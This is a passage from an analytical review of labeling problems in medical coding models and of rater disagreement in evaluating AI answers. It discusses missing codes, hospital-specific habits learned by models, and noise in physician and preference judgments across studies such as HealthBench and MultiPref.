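Shing and colleagues use the extreme profiles as a control, reasoning that these would leave F1 unchanged if style were just noise. The large drops show that the model follows its instructions, but not that each site needs its own profile, because a bad instruction can lower the score even if all sites code alike. Giving the model an ordinary profile from the wrong site would test more directly whether sites need their own profiles.

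Shing and colleagues also tried a separate profile for each note, scored from that note's own reference codes. This reveals something about the answer, so the method couldn't be used on a new patient. Even then, F1 reached only 58.0 to 70.9 on the outpatient datasets. The rest of the shortfall could be model error, mistakes in the reference codes, or aspects of style that ten scores don't capture. The researchers call their results a lower bound on what modeling style can recover, but that holds only if the gains they measured came from style.

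### Why the method failed on hospital stays

On MIMIC-IV, the matched profile lowered F1 from 48.8 to 46.1, and even profiles scored from the reference codes reached only 47.9. Shing and colleagues suspect that their rubric doesn't suit hospital stays. They designed it around outpatient notes, which average 2.3 codes, while the MIMIC-IV stays average 14.5. The hospital's profile is already near the top of the scale, at 4.5 for problem scope and 4.0 for other illnesses, so it can't go much higher.

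The all-1s score on MIMIC-IV was 10.7, which again shows how strongly F1 depends on the number of codes. A model that listed one correct code against a reference list of 14.5 codes would get an F1 of about 13.

The model also had less evidence than the hospital's coders, who worked from the full record of each stay while the model received only the discharge summary. Yuan and colleagues avoided MIMIC data partly because it is hard to tell whether the note alone supports a given code. If a coder found kidney disease in a consultant's report and the discharge summary doesn't mention it, the model will probably miss it whatever style it has been told to follow. Scoring would count that as the model's mistake, although neither the coder's style nor the model's coding ability caused it.

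## What do models trained on medical codes learn?

Most automated coding models are trained on a large set of notes to match the codes that hospital staff assigned as closely as possible. A code may be missing from a note because the patient didn't have the condition or because the coder skipped it. The training data don't distinguish between these cases, so training counts the code as wrong for that note in both.

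### How training penalizes a correct answer

For each code, a typical model outputs a probability, p, that the code belongs on the chart. Training usually tries to minimize a loss, which is −log(p) if the coder assigned the code and −log(1 − p) if not. Suppose a note clearly documents hypertension and the model gives that code a probability of 0.95. If the coder recorded hypertension, the loss is 0.05. If the coder forgot, the loss is 3.0, nearly sixty times as much, although the note supports the model's prediction in both cases.

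Over many similar charts, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability p equals the share of charts in which coders assigned the code. If the software reports any code with a probability above 0.5, it will therefore do on every chart what coders did on most of them. Suppose coders record documented hypertension 70 percent of the time. A well-trained model gives it a probability of 0.7, and the software reports it on every such chart, including the 30 percent that coders missed. If coders record it only 30 percent of the time, the model gives it 0.3, and the software omits it from every chart, including the 30 percent where coders recorded it.

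Even then, the model may be able to recognize the condition. Random omissions, like random slips, don't change how the model ranks the charts, so a lower cutoff will find many of the missed cases. But if one ward's coders skip the code more often than another's, no single cutoff will suit both wards.

### A Danish model that learned to leave codes out

A large Danish study shows this happening with real records. *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026) used 5.8 million records of 1.8 million patients, from nearly every specialty in eastern Denmark between 2006 and 2016. Physicians and secretaries had assigned the codes. The model's F1 against those codes was 71.8 percent, but it did much worse on codes that staff mostly use for secondary diagnoses.

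The researchers examined three groups of such codes. They lowered the model's cutoff to 0.05 for suicide-related behavior and 0.1 for the other two. For each group, they then read 50 randomly chosen records that the model had flagged but staff had not coded.

| | Suicide-related behavior | Overweight and obesity | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that staff coded | 389 | 4,870 | 23,510 |
| Share the model found at the standard cutoff | 21.3% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
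| Share it found at the lower cutoff | 64.5% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Uncoded cases it flagged at the lower cutoff | 917 | 6,551 | 25,529 |
| Share of the 50 that reviewers supported | 86% | 76% | 74% |

For hypertension, the 74 percent includes only records that mention the condition. Another 10 percent described patients who were taking drugs for high blood pressure but had no written diagnosis.

The researchers used a method that shows which words influence a prediction to examine how the model handled suicide codes. The model relied on the right words, such as explicit mentions of suicide, but still gave these cases low scores. They concluded that the most likely reason was missing codes in the training data. Staff had little financial reason to record these codes, because Denmark excludes them from its payment calculations. The World Health Organization also cites doctors' wish to protect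 patients from stigma as a reason the codes go unrecorded.

These results fit the arithmetic of the loss. Of the cases the model flagged at the lower cutoff, staff had coded about 21 percent for suicide-related behavior, 37 percent for weight and 44 percent for hypertension. The model's success at the standard cutoff followed the same order and was lowest for suicide-related behavior, the condition staff most often left out.

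If 74 percent of the uncoded hypertension cases were real, staff recorded 23,510 cases and left out roughly 18,900. That estimate is uncertain because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The paper's introduction also gives a lower range for the three checks, 66 to 72 percent. The reviewers mainly checked whether the record mentioned the condition, and a coder might leave out old, stable hypertension on purpose, so some of the omissions may reflect coding style.

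More data did not remove the problem. Increasing the training set from 50,000 patients to 1.8 million raised F1 from 59.9 to 71.8 percent, but the researchers measured F1 against the same staff's codes. Some of the gain could come from the model better predicting when staff would leave a code out.

Other Danish studies suggest that a code's presence can be much better evidence than its absence. In *Validation of anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa diagnosis*, reviewers confirmed 372 of 400 eating disorder codes (93 percent). In *Assessing the accuracy gap in early postoperative complication*, codes captured only 218 of the 1,047 complications that reviewers found in the records. About half of the 439 complications that were coded also had no match in the manual review, so for surgical complications even a code that is present may be a poor label.

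### Missing codes in the standard research data

For years, most published coding models learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers usually treated its codes as correct, although nobody had systematically checked them.

Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that checking every admission would take two coders more than two years, so they used software instead. It searched the list of diagnoses near the end of each discharge summary for the 400 most common codes, and the researchers compared the results with the codes on file. For the ten codes the hospital used most, between 0 and 35 percent of occurrences appeared to be missing. Hypertension, the most common, was missing about 3,300 times (16 percent).

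A qualified coder and a doctoral student with no professional coding experience then checked up to ten of the software's suggestions for each code. Of the suggestions that the hospital had not coded, they marked 88 percent as correct, with a kappa of 0.8.

The 35 percent figure is for the worst of ten codes, so it doesn't describe the whole database. It could also be too high or too low. The software read only the diagnosis list, usually about ten words long, so it missed conditions that doctors described elsewhere. But it might also find "septicemia" in the list when the coder had used a more specific code based on another part of the chart. Searle and colleagues acknowledge that some of their septicemia findings may be such errors.

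They also found that longer diagnosis lists had more missing codes (a correlation of 0.50). They suggest that coders under time pressure miss more in complicated cases. That may be true, but a longer list also gives a coder more chances to leave something out.

In *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention*, Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2020) trained a model on MIMIC-III to identify patients' medical problems from their notes. To see whether it could find conditions that the coders had missed, they checked its 50 most confident "false positives," meaning problems that the model predicted but the hospital had not coded. The patient did have the problem in 37 of these cases (74 percent).

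The researchers point out that a perfect score against the codes would have been a bad sign, because it would have meant the model had learned to copy the coders' mistakes, which it evidently had not. The loss can explain both this result and the Danish one, though they may seem to conflict. A model can assign a high probability to an uncoded condition if coders usually record that condition when the notes contain similar evidence, but is unlikely to if they usually skip it.

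The 74 percent probably overstates how often the model was right when it predicted a problem that hadn't been coded, because Lovelace and colleagues picked the cases where it was most confident. They also judged whether patients had the problem, without necessarily following coding rules, so some of the 37 might not have belonged on the bill.

### Codes with no evidence in the note

MIMIC data also has the opposite problem, where the evidence for a code is in a part of the chart that the model never sees. If a surgeon described an operation only in a separate report, the operation's code may be right even though nothing in the discharge summary supports it.

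For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to recode 302 MIMIC-III hospital stays and mark the words that supported each code. The coders could read many kinds of notes and see the original codes. After finishing a chart, they could go back and look for evidence for any original codes they had left out. Even so, they assigned only 2,370 of the 5,250 original codes (45.1 percent). They also added about 3.5 new codes per stay.

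More than 37 percent of the stays had no operative notes in the database, and without them the coders couldn't assign procedure codes. Procedure codes made up about a third of the codes they failed to match. Leaving those out raises agreement only to about 55 percent, so missing operative notes can't explain most of the difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that coding standards had also changed since the hospital coded the stays, but they say this is impossible to verify without knowing how the hospital did its coding. Disagreement between coders, which is common for hospital stays, probably accounts for some of the rest.

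Of the passages supporting the codes that the new coders assigned to hospital stays, 87 percent came from discharge summaries. A second team coded some of the same patients' charts for physicians' fees, and only 28.5 percent of their evidence came from discharge summaries. How much a model misses by reading only the summary therefore depends on whether it is coding the hospital's bill or the physician's.

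A newer version of the database, MIMIC-IV, has the same weakness. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the discharge summaries for a passage supporting each of 1.77 million assigned codes. It found none for 20.6 percent of them. The model could have overlooked some evidence, and it probably accepted some weak evidence too. When the researchers checked their initial collection of passages with a language model, only 77 percent plausibly supported their codes.

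A model trained to reproduce an unsupported code has to predict it from whatever else is in the note. For example, if many patients with diabetes also have a kidney disease code whose evidence is in another document, the model may learn to add kidney disease whenever a note mentions diabetes. The original coder relied on evidence elsewhere in the chart, but an auditor who checked the model's output against the note would have good reason to reject the code.

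Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on evidence helps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in three ways and scored each version on two benchmarks, the outpatient ACI notes and the recoded MDACE hospital stays.

| Training data | F1 on ACI | F1 on MDACE |
|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 notes with their codes | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| The same notes, with supporting evidence extracted by a language model | 53.6 | 55.7 |
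| 248 notes with evidence, plus 200,000 short passages paired with codes | 67.3 | 57.2 |

Adding evidence to the large set of notes accounts for 8.7 of the 10.2 points gained on the hospital stays. This is good evidence that training on codes alone had not reliably taught the model which parts of a note mattered. On ACI, adding evidence accounts for only 5.7 of the 19.4 points gained. The 248 notes came from the two benchmarks' own training sets, but those notes were a tiny minority in the larger set, which was mostly MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. Some of the gain on ACI may therefore have come from learning how that benchmark's coders work.

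Even a good benchmark can penalize a model for following the guidelines. In one ACI note, a woman sprains her wrist by hitting her arm on a pole while playing tennis. The model coded the sprain, the collision and the tennis. The reference list has only the sprain, so the other two codes counted as errors and precision was 1/3. Zhang and colleagues argue that the benchmark is missing two codes. But the MDACE coders disagreed about external-cause codes like these, which are not essential for billing, so the benchmark's coders may have left them out as a matter of style.

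### When a coding model moves

If a model has learned one hospital's coding habits, it should do worse at another hospital. Several studies have found that models do worse at a new hospital, but the patients and the way doctors write also differ, so a lower score doesn't show which difference caused it.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, trained a model on 2019–2021 discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Its F1 was 0.802 on other summaries from the same hospital and period, 0.779 on that hospital's summaries from late 2024, and 0.636 on summaries from a hospital in Taitung. The small drop over time suggests that coding at the Kaohsiung hospital had changed little, although its coders were using a prototype of the system by late 2024. If they sometimes accepted its suggestions without much thought, their codes would have moved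 closer to the model's output, which would have hidden some of any change.

Rare diseases can't explain the whole drop at the second hospital, because the score on the 50 most common codes also fell, from 0.920 to 0.757. Dai and colleagues warn that coding practices change with guidelines, hospital policies, coder training and efforts to optimize billing. Their experiment doesn't separate any of these from differences in patients or in how doctors write.

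Retraining the model on the new hospital's records helps narrow down why the original does worse there. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of models that predict complications in intensive care, recommends comparing a transferred model with one trained only on the new site's data. If both do badly, the new patients may be harder to predict. If only the transferred model does badly, the relationship between the records and the labels has probably changed.

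*Development and external validation of automated ICD-10 coding from discharge summaries* reports a similar comparison. Researchers trained a model on 15,329 summaries from a hospital in Bangkok, then applied it to MIMIC-III, which comes from a hospital in Boston. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all cutoffs, was 0.66 in Bangkok and 0.37 in Boston. Further training on the Boston data raised the Boston figure to 0.69.

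The model could therefore handle the Boston summaries once it relearned how to connect them to codes. Local coding practice is one possible reason it had to relearn this, but the further training would also have taught it about Boston's patients and its doctors' phrasing. The hospital also originally coded these stays in ICD-9, so someone had to convert the codes to ICD-10 for this test.

Comparing code systems within one hospital's data doesn't isolate the effect of coding practice either. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) retrained several existing models separately on the MIMIC-IV stays coded in ICD-9 and those coded in ICD-10. The best model had an F1 of 62.6 on the ICD-9 stays (*Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9*) and 58.5 on the ICD-10 stays (*Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*). But the two sets contain different stays, and ICD-10 has far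 more codes to choose from.

The clearest sign of a learned habit is the length of a model's list of codes. Zhang and colleagues also tested PLM-ICD, an older type of model, after training it mostly on MIMIC-IV hospital stays. On the ACI outpatient notes, it had a recall of 65 percent but a precision of 12.5 percent, so it listed about five codes for every code in the reference set. The model appears to have kept producing the long lists that suit hospital stays. Coding habits explain only part of the difference in length, because hospital patients also have more illnesses.

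Other models have transferred well. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) applied models trained on MIMIC-III to 1,118 notes from other sources, each labeled with up to five ICD-9 codes. The scores were comparable to those on MIMIC-III, but they measured how well the models ranked patients, not whether the models produced the right list of diagnoses. A model can rank patients correctly at a new hospital and still report too many or too few diagnoses, because its cutoff suits the old hospital.

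Training on data from many hospitals also seems to help models work at new ones. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) found that a single model trained across many centers performed well at new ones, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. With 208 hospitals in the study's database, a new hospital will often resemble one in the training data.

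None of these studies had coders from both hospitals code the same notes, which would have held the patients and the writing constant, so we can't tell how much of the drop in each study came from differences in coding practice.

### A sepsis alert trained on billing codes

A coding model is meant to reproduce codes, whereas developers of clinical prediction models want to predict the illness itself. They often use codes as labels anyway, because codes are cheap and plentiful.

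Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, used billing codes to identify sepsis when it built a model to warn of the condition. The codes identify patients whose sepsis a clinician recognized and wrote down. When Rhee's team compared codes with clinical criteria, the codes identified only about 32 percent of the cases that chart reviewers found, so a model trained this way has probably learned to treat many patients with sepsis as if they didn't have it.

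In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They defined sepsis mainly by clinical criteria. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the first higher only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It set off alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

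In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model performed well when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, it did about as well as guessing.

This suggests that the model had mostly learned a labeler's habit, in this case when doctors suspect and treat sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics, and the model can use those orders because they are in the record. Such a model can look accurate in testing but be of little use as an early warning.

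Epic revised the model in 2022, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients, according to the news site STAT. Local training should help with differences between hospitals. But if the labels still depend on what clinicians notice, local training may also fit the model more closely to one hospital's habits.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

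In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. A network correctly identified whether an image came from NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9 percent of the time.

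Knowing where an image came from was very useful for predicting its label. The researchers scored predictions by how often a random image with pneumonia ranked above a random image without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.86, using no information about the lungs. A model trained on images from both places scored 0.93 on new images from them but 0.82 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

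This model had learned an institution's habits. Staff at different hospitals use different scanners and place markers differently on the film, which can reveal where an image came from. Even if experts had labeled every image perfectly, pneumonia would still have been far more common at Mount Sinai, and the model could still have improved its predictions by recognizing the hospital. Better labeling alone therefore wouldn't have solved the problem, but testing the model at a new hospital revealed it.

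### Cost in place of need

A model can also go wrong even when its labels are accurate and its predictions are good. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that chose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

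The cost predictions were reasonably accurate for both Black and White patients. But health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients who scored high enough to enter the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

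The main fault here was a badly chosen target. The patients' costs were labeled correctly, and a second accountant would have reached the same totals, so the labels were highly reliable. They were valid measures of spending but not of need. The gap in spending reflected how institutions treated their patients, but the developers chose to predict spending.

Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk patients under a model that predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead. That count is closer to the information the program needed, but it relies on recorded diagnoses, so a person whose doctor rarely orders tests could still look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which likewise showed that Black patients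 were sicker than white patients with the same score.

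## Why do people disagree when they judge AI answers?

HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test chatbots, is probably the AI evaluation work most like medical coding. In both, trained people apply written rules to a text. For HealthBench, physicians read a chatbot's response and marked whether it met a written criterion.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) investigates the sources of physicians' disagreements. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response in one conversation with one of 34 criteria. In 94.1 percent of cases, exactly two physicians gave a judgment. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

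The physicians agreed only somewhat more often than chance would predict. They marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35 percent of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.36, within the range that medical coders reach for the main diagnosis of a hospital stay.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

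Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, review 14 studies of doctors' decisions using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors. Level noise means that some people are stricter than others throughout. Pattern noise means that people differ from case to case, even if they are equally strict overall. Occasion noise means that one person judges the same case differently at different times. (Kahneman's scheme treats occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, but here it is clearer to keep them apart.)

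Suppose two physicians, A and B, grade the same 100 responses. If A passes 80 and B passes 60, that is level noise. If both pass 70, but A fails responses that don't mention side effects and B fails those that don't ask the patient any questions, that is pattern noise. If A passes a response on Monday and fails the same one on Friday, that is occasion noise.

Occasion noise resembles a coder's random slips, while level noise and stable patterns are labeler practice.

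### What the decomposition found

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the marks into a part that depends on the physician, a part that depends on the criterion, and everything else.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share measures level noise, which is how much physicians differ in their average strictness. The variance of 0.0043 means physicians' pass rates had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If the average physician passes 76 percent of cases, a fairly strict one passes 69 percent and a fairly lenient one 82 percent. These differences explain little of the disagreement. When the researchers dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

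The criterion share mostly reflects how much easier some criteria are to meet than others, a difference physicians can agree on. When Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of it.

They interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but this overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the case, so if both physicians pass a good response and fail a bad one, that variation also ends up in the residual. Its size can be roughly estimated from the disagreement rate of about 0.225. Two marks on the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so the average variance within a case is about 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.11, or about 62 percent of the total variance of 0.18. At least 20 of the residual's 82 percentage points must therefore come from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on.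 By the same arithmetic, differences in overall strictness account for only about 4 percent of the disagreement.

The researchers also tried a model in which each physician could be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. These differences accounted for about half of the variation attributed to the criteria, or roughly 8 percent of all the variation, more than three times the share for overall strictness. They are the closest thing in HealthBench to a coding style, but the paper mentions them only briefly, as a limitation of the main model.

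Most other explanations did not account for the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how much disagreement they produced, and a model given the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good responses and split on borderline ones, but some of that pattern is true by definition because the researchers measured quality by the physicians' own marks.

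### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest clue came from a subset of 8,526 cases. Physicians had already sorted the conversations, in a separate group process, by whether they involved uncertainty and, if so, whether more information could resolve it.

| Conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
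| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement, although the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25 does not rule out a modest one. Two physicians can evidently agree that medicine has no firm answer and that a response handled this well. But if a user asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and the other a ten-year-old.

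Incomplete discharge summaries went with more disagreement in Azzeri's coding audit, too.

But nobody tested whether adding the missing details to the same conversations would have reduced disagreement. The groups may also differ in other ways, including which criteria the physicians applied. Criteria about whether a chatbot sought more context had the highest disagreement of any type, at 30.0 percent. The three categories together explain only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement.

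### Strict individuals and shared habits

HealthBench is evidence against the idea that raters disagree mainly because some are much stricter than others. This is consistent with the evidence from Calgary, where coders who shared a manager and similar training differed little from one another. Coding differed more between institutions, whereas HealthBench's physicians all worked for the same project.

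Differences in strictness can still matter in smaller groups of raters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged the same 50 AI answers by the same criterion, and one passed 52 percent while the other passed 70 percent. Developers would get quite different ideas of how safe the system was depending on which clinician they relied on. Level noise can also affect rating scales. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters agreed more on how consultations ranked than on what scores they should get.

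Preference labels largely remove the effect of differences in strictness, because a rater who is strict about everything marks down both responses and can still pick the same winner as a lenient colleague. Strictness is therefore a bigger concern for scores and pass marks than for the labels that train most reward models. Pattern noise doesn't cancel out like this, because a rater who dislikes long answers will mark down only the longer response.

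The decomposition also can't detect a habit that all the physicians share. Suppose every physician passes any response that advises seeing a doctor, even when the advice is useless. They would agree perfectly on those responses, and the physician share would be zero. The same would happen if the criteria rewarded such advice.

Narrower criteria tend to improve agreement, but they can also make ratings less valid. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), criteria written for a specific medical case gave more reproducible rankings than several of the broader ratings. But Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers worked hard to get consistent ratings of television violence, and their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show with a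 lot of fighting. The raters agreed because they followed the rules, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

Raters can also share habits that no one taught them. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred pairs of chatbot responses and had people uncover the text with a mouse as they read. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They tended to skip words near the end of a response, especially in the response they rejected. If a response has a serious mistake in its last paragraph, all three may miss the mistake and agree that the response is the better one.

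### Raters who disagree with themselves

No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate stable patterns from chance. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could be 20 to 40 percent of the residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists who reexamined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Their estimate is a guess by analogy, and pathologists may be unusually inconsistent on borderline slides.

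Other doctors also change their minds. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study by Rutkow in which surgeons gave opinions on the same written cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on preference labels. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better."

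This puts a limit on how much two raters can be expected to agree. Suppose a rater has a usual preference for each pair and chooses accordingly with probability q. Leaving ties aside, the chance of making the same choice twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so one label in five would go against the rater's usual preference. Two equally inconsistent raters with identical tastes would also agree only 68 percent of the time.

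Raters in the mouse-tracking study had an alpha of 0.25, which means they agreed about 62 percent of the time if their choices were split evenly between two responses. If they were as inconsistent as the ten participants above, occasion noise alone could explain most of their disagreement. This comparison is shaky because the tasks differed and one of the figures comes from only ten people. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

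Some judgments are much steadier than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But similarity may be easier to judge consistently than which response is better.

### When preferences diverge

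Preference datasets often hide disagreement because their developers release one combined label for each pair. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two widely used datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness.

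The researchers counted preferences as diverging when raters preferred different responses, unless every rater had only a slight preference or called it a tie. By this rule, preferences diverged in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

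Raters disagreed on 39 percent of the general chatbot answer pairs in MultiPref, while physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the health cases in HealthBench. Much of this gap could come from the number of raters, because MultiPref had twice as many per pair as most HealthBench cases, which gave more chances for someone to differ. If every rater independently had a 12 percent chance of going against the usual choice, two raters would disagree on about 21 percent of items, and four would fail to be unanimous on about 40 percent.

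Zhang and his coauthors read samples of the pairs to find out why preferences differed, and sorted them by cause. Each pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, such as style in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
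| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Some causes of disagreement among raters have close parallels in medical coding. A rater who prefers short answers resembles a coder who records only the main complaint. Raters have to guess what the user wanted when a request is ambiguous, much as coders have to guess what the doctor meant when a discharge summary is vague. Taste has no real counterpart, because coders aren't supposed to prefer one diagnosis to another.

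Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not their errors, but their evidence doesn't quite support this. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, so a disagreement labeled "length" is one where the responses differed in length and the researchers thought this mattered. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58.

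The table also has no row for a rater who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Its last row covers the AI's mistakes, which some raters may have missed and others forgiven. A careless label on two responses of different lengths would probably have been counted under length.

### Information or error?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that people can legitimately label the same item differently, because it has several plausible answers or because the answer depends on a person's point of view. Plank calls these differences "human label variation." Researchers have long combined several people's labels into one, usually by majority vote, and discarded the rest as noise. Plank objects that this practice assumes a single correct answer exists.

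An example in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), by Xu, Santosh and Plank, shows how a majority vote can hide reasonable disagreement. Raters read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 people, 82 thought it did, 17 thought the text left this open, and 1 thought the text contradicted it. The 17 have a point, because something can be generally true of technology but false of electronics. If the only label kept is "follows", their answer counts as wrong, and the label is the same as if all 100 people had chosen it.

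Xu and colleagues go further for preference data, arguing that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself because it reflects the variety of human values. They compare this to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissents. This argument would hold even if keeping the dissenting labels didn't make the model more accurate. But it applies only to labels that express a real view, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to tell from mistakes.

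Raters do make a lot of mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four people label 500 items of the same kind as the electronics example and explain each label. At least a month later, the four reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them. They did not endorse about 11 percent of their own explanations, and 37.6 percent of the items had at least one label that the person who gave it no longer supported.

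Removing those labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels whose explanations most of the other raters accepted raised it to 0.69. So mistakes had lowered agreement considerably, but the items still averaged 1.28 different labels each after the stricter check. The researchers deliberately chose items on which people disagreed, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary data. Reading other people's explanations could also have persuaded some raters to abandon a reasonable minority view.

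The case for treating disagreement as error is strongest when averaging ratings makes them more reliable, but averaging can do this whether raters differ through carelessness or conviction. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes. One clinician's overall score had a reliability of 0.272, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average of three had a reliability of 0.529. This improvement doesn't show why the clinicians disagreed, and averaging doesn't remove any habit they share.

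Whether to average should depend on the question. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, from those that draw on people's own beliefs, such as spotting sexist language. They would try to remove disagreement from the first kind and keep it in the second, while still looking for careless mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates tasks with one truth for everybody from tasks where the truth can differ from person to person. A rater who always prefers brief answers is biased when judging which answer is best for everyone, but may be entirely right about which one suits that rater.

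Preference labels often mix judgments of accuracy with judgments of readability. A rater comparing two answers about a drug dose may prefer one because it gives the right dose and the other because it is easier to read. If the label records only the winner, nobody can tell afterwards whether raters disagreed about accuracy or readability, or which part of the disagreement to keep.

People may also have no real preference about the answers they rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of surveys in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated out of 100, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and judged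 that 57 percent reflected no real preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, we can infer little from that figure about how common such labels are.

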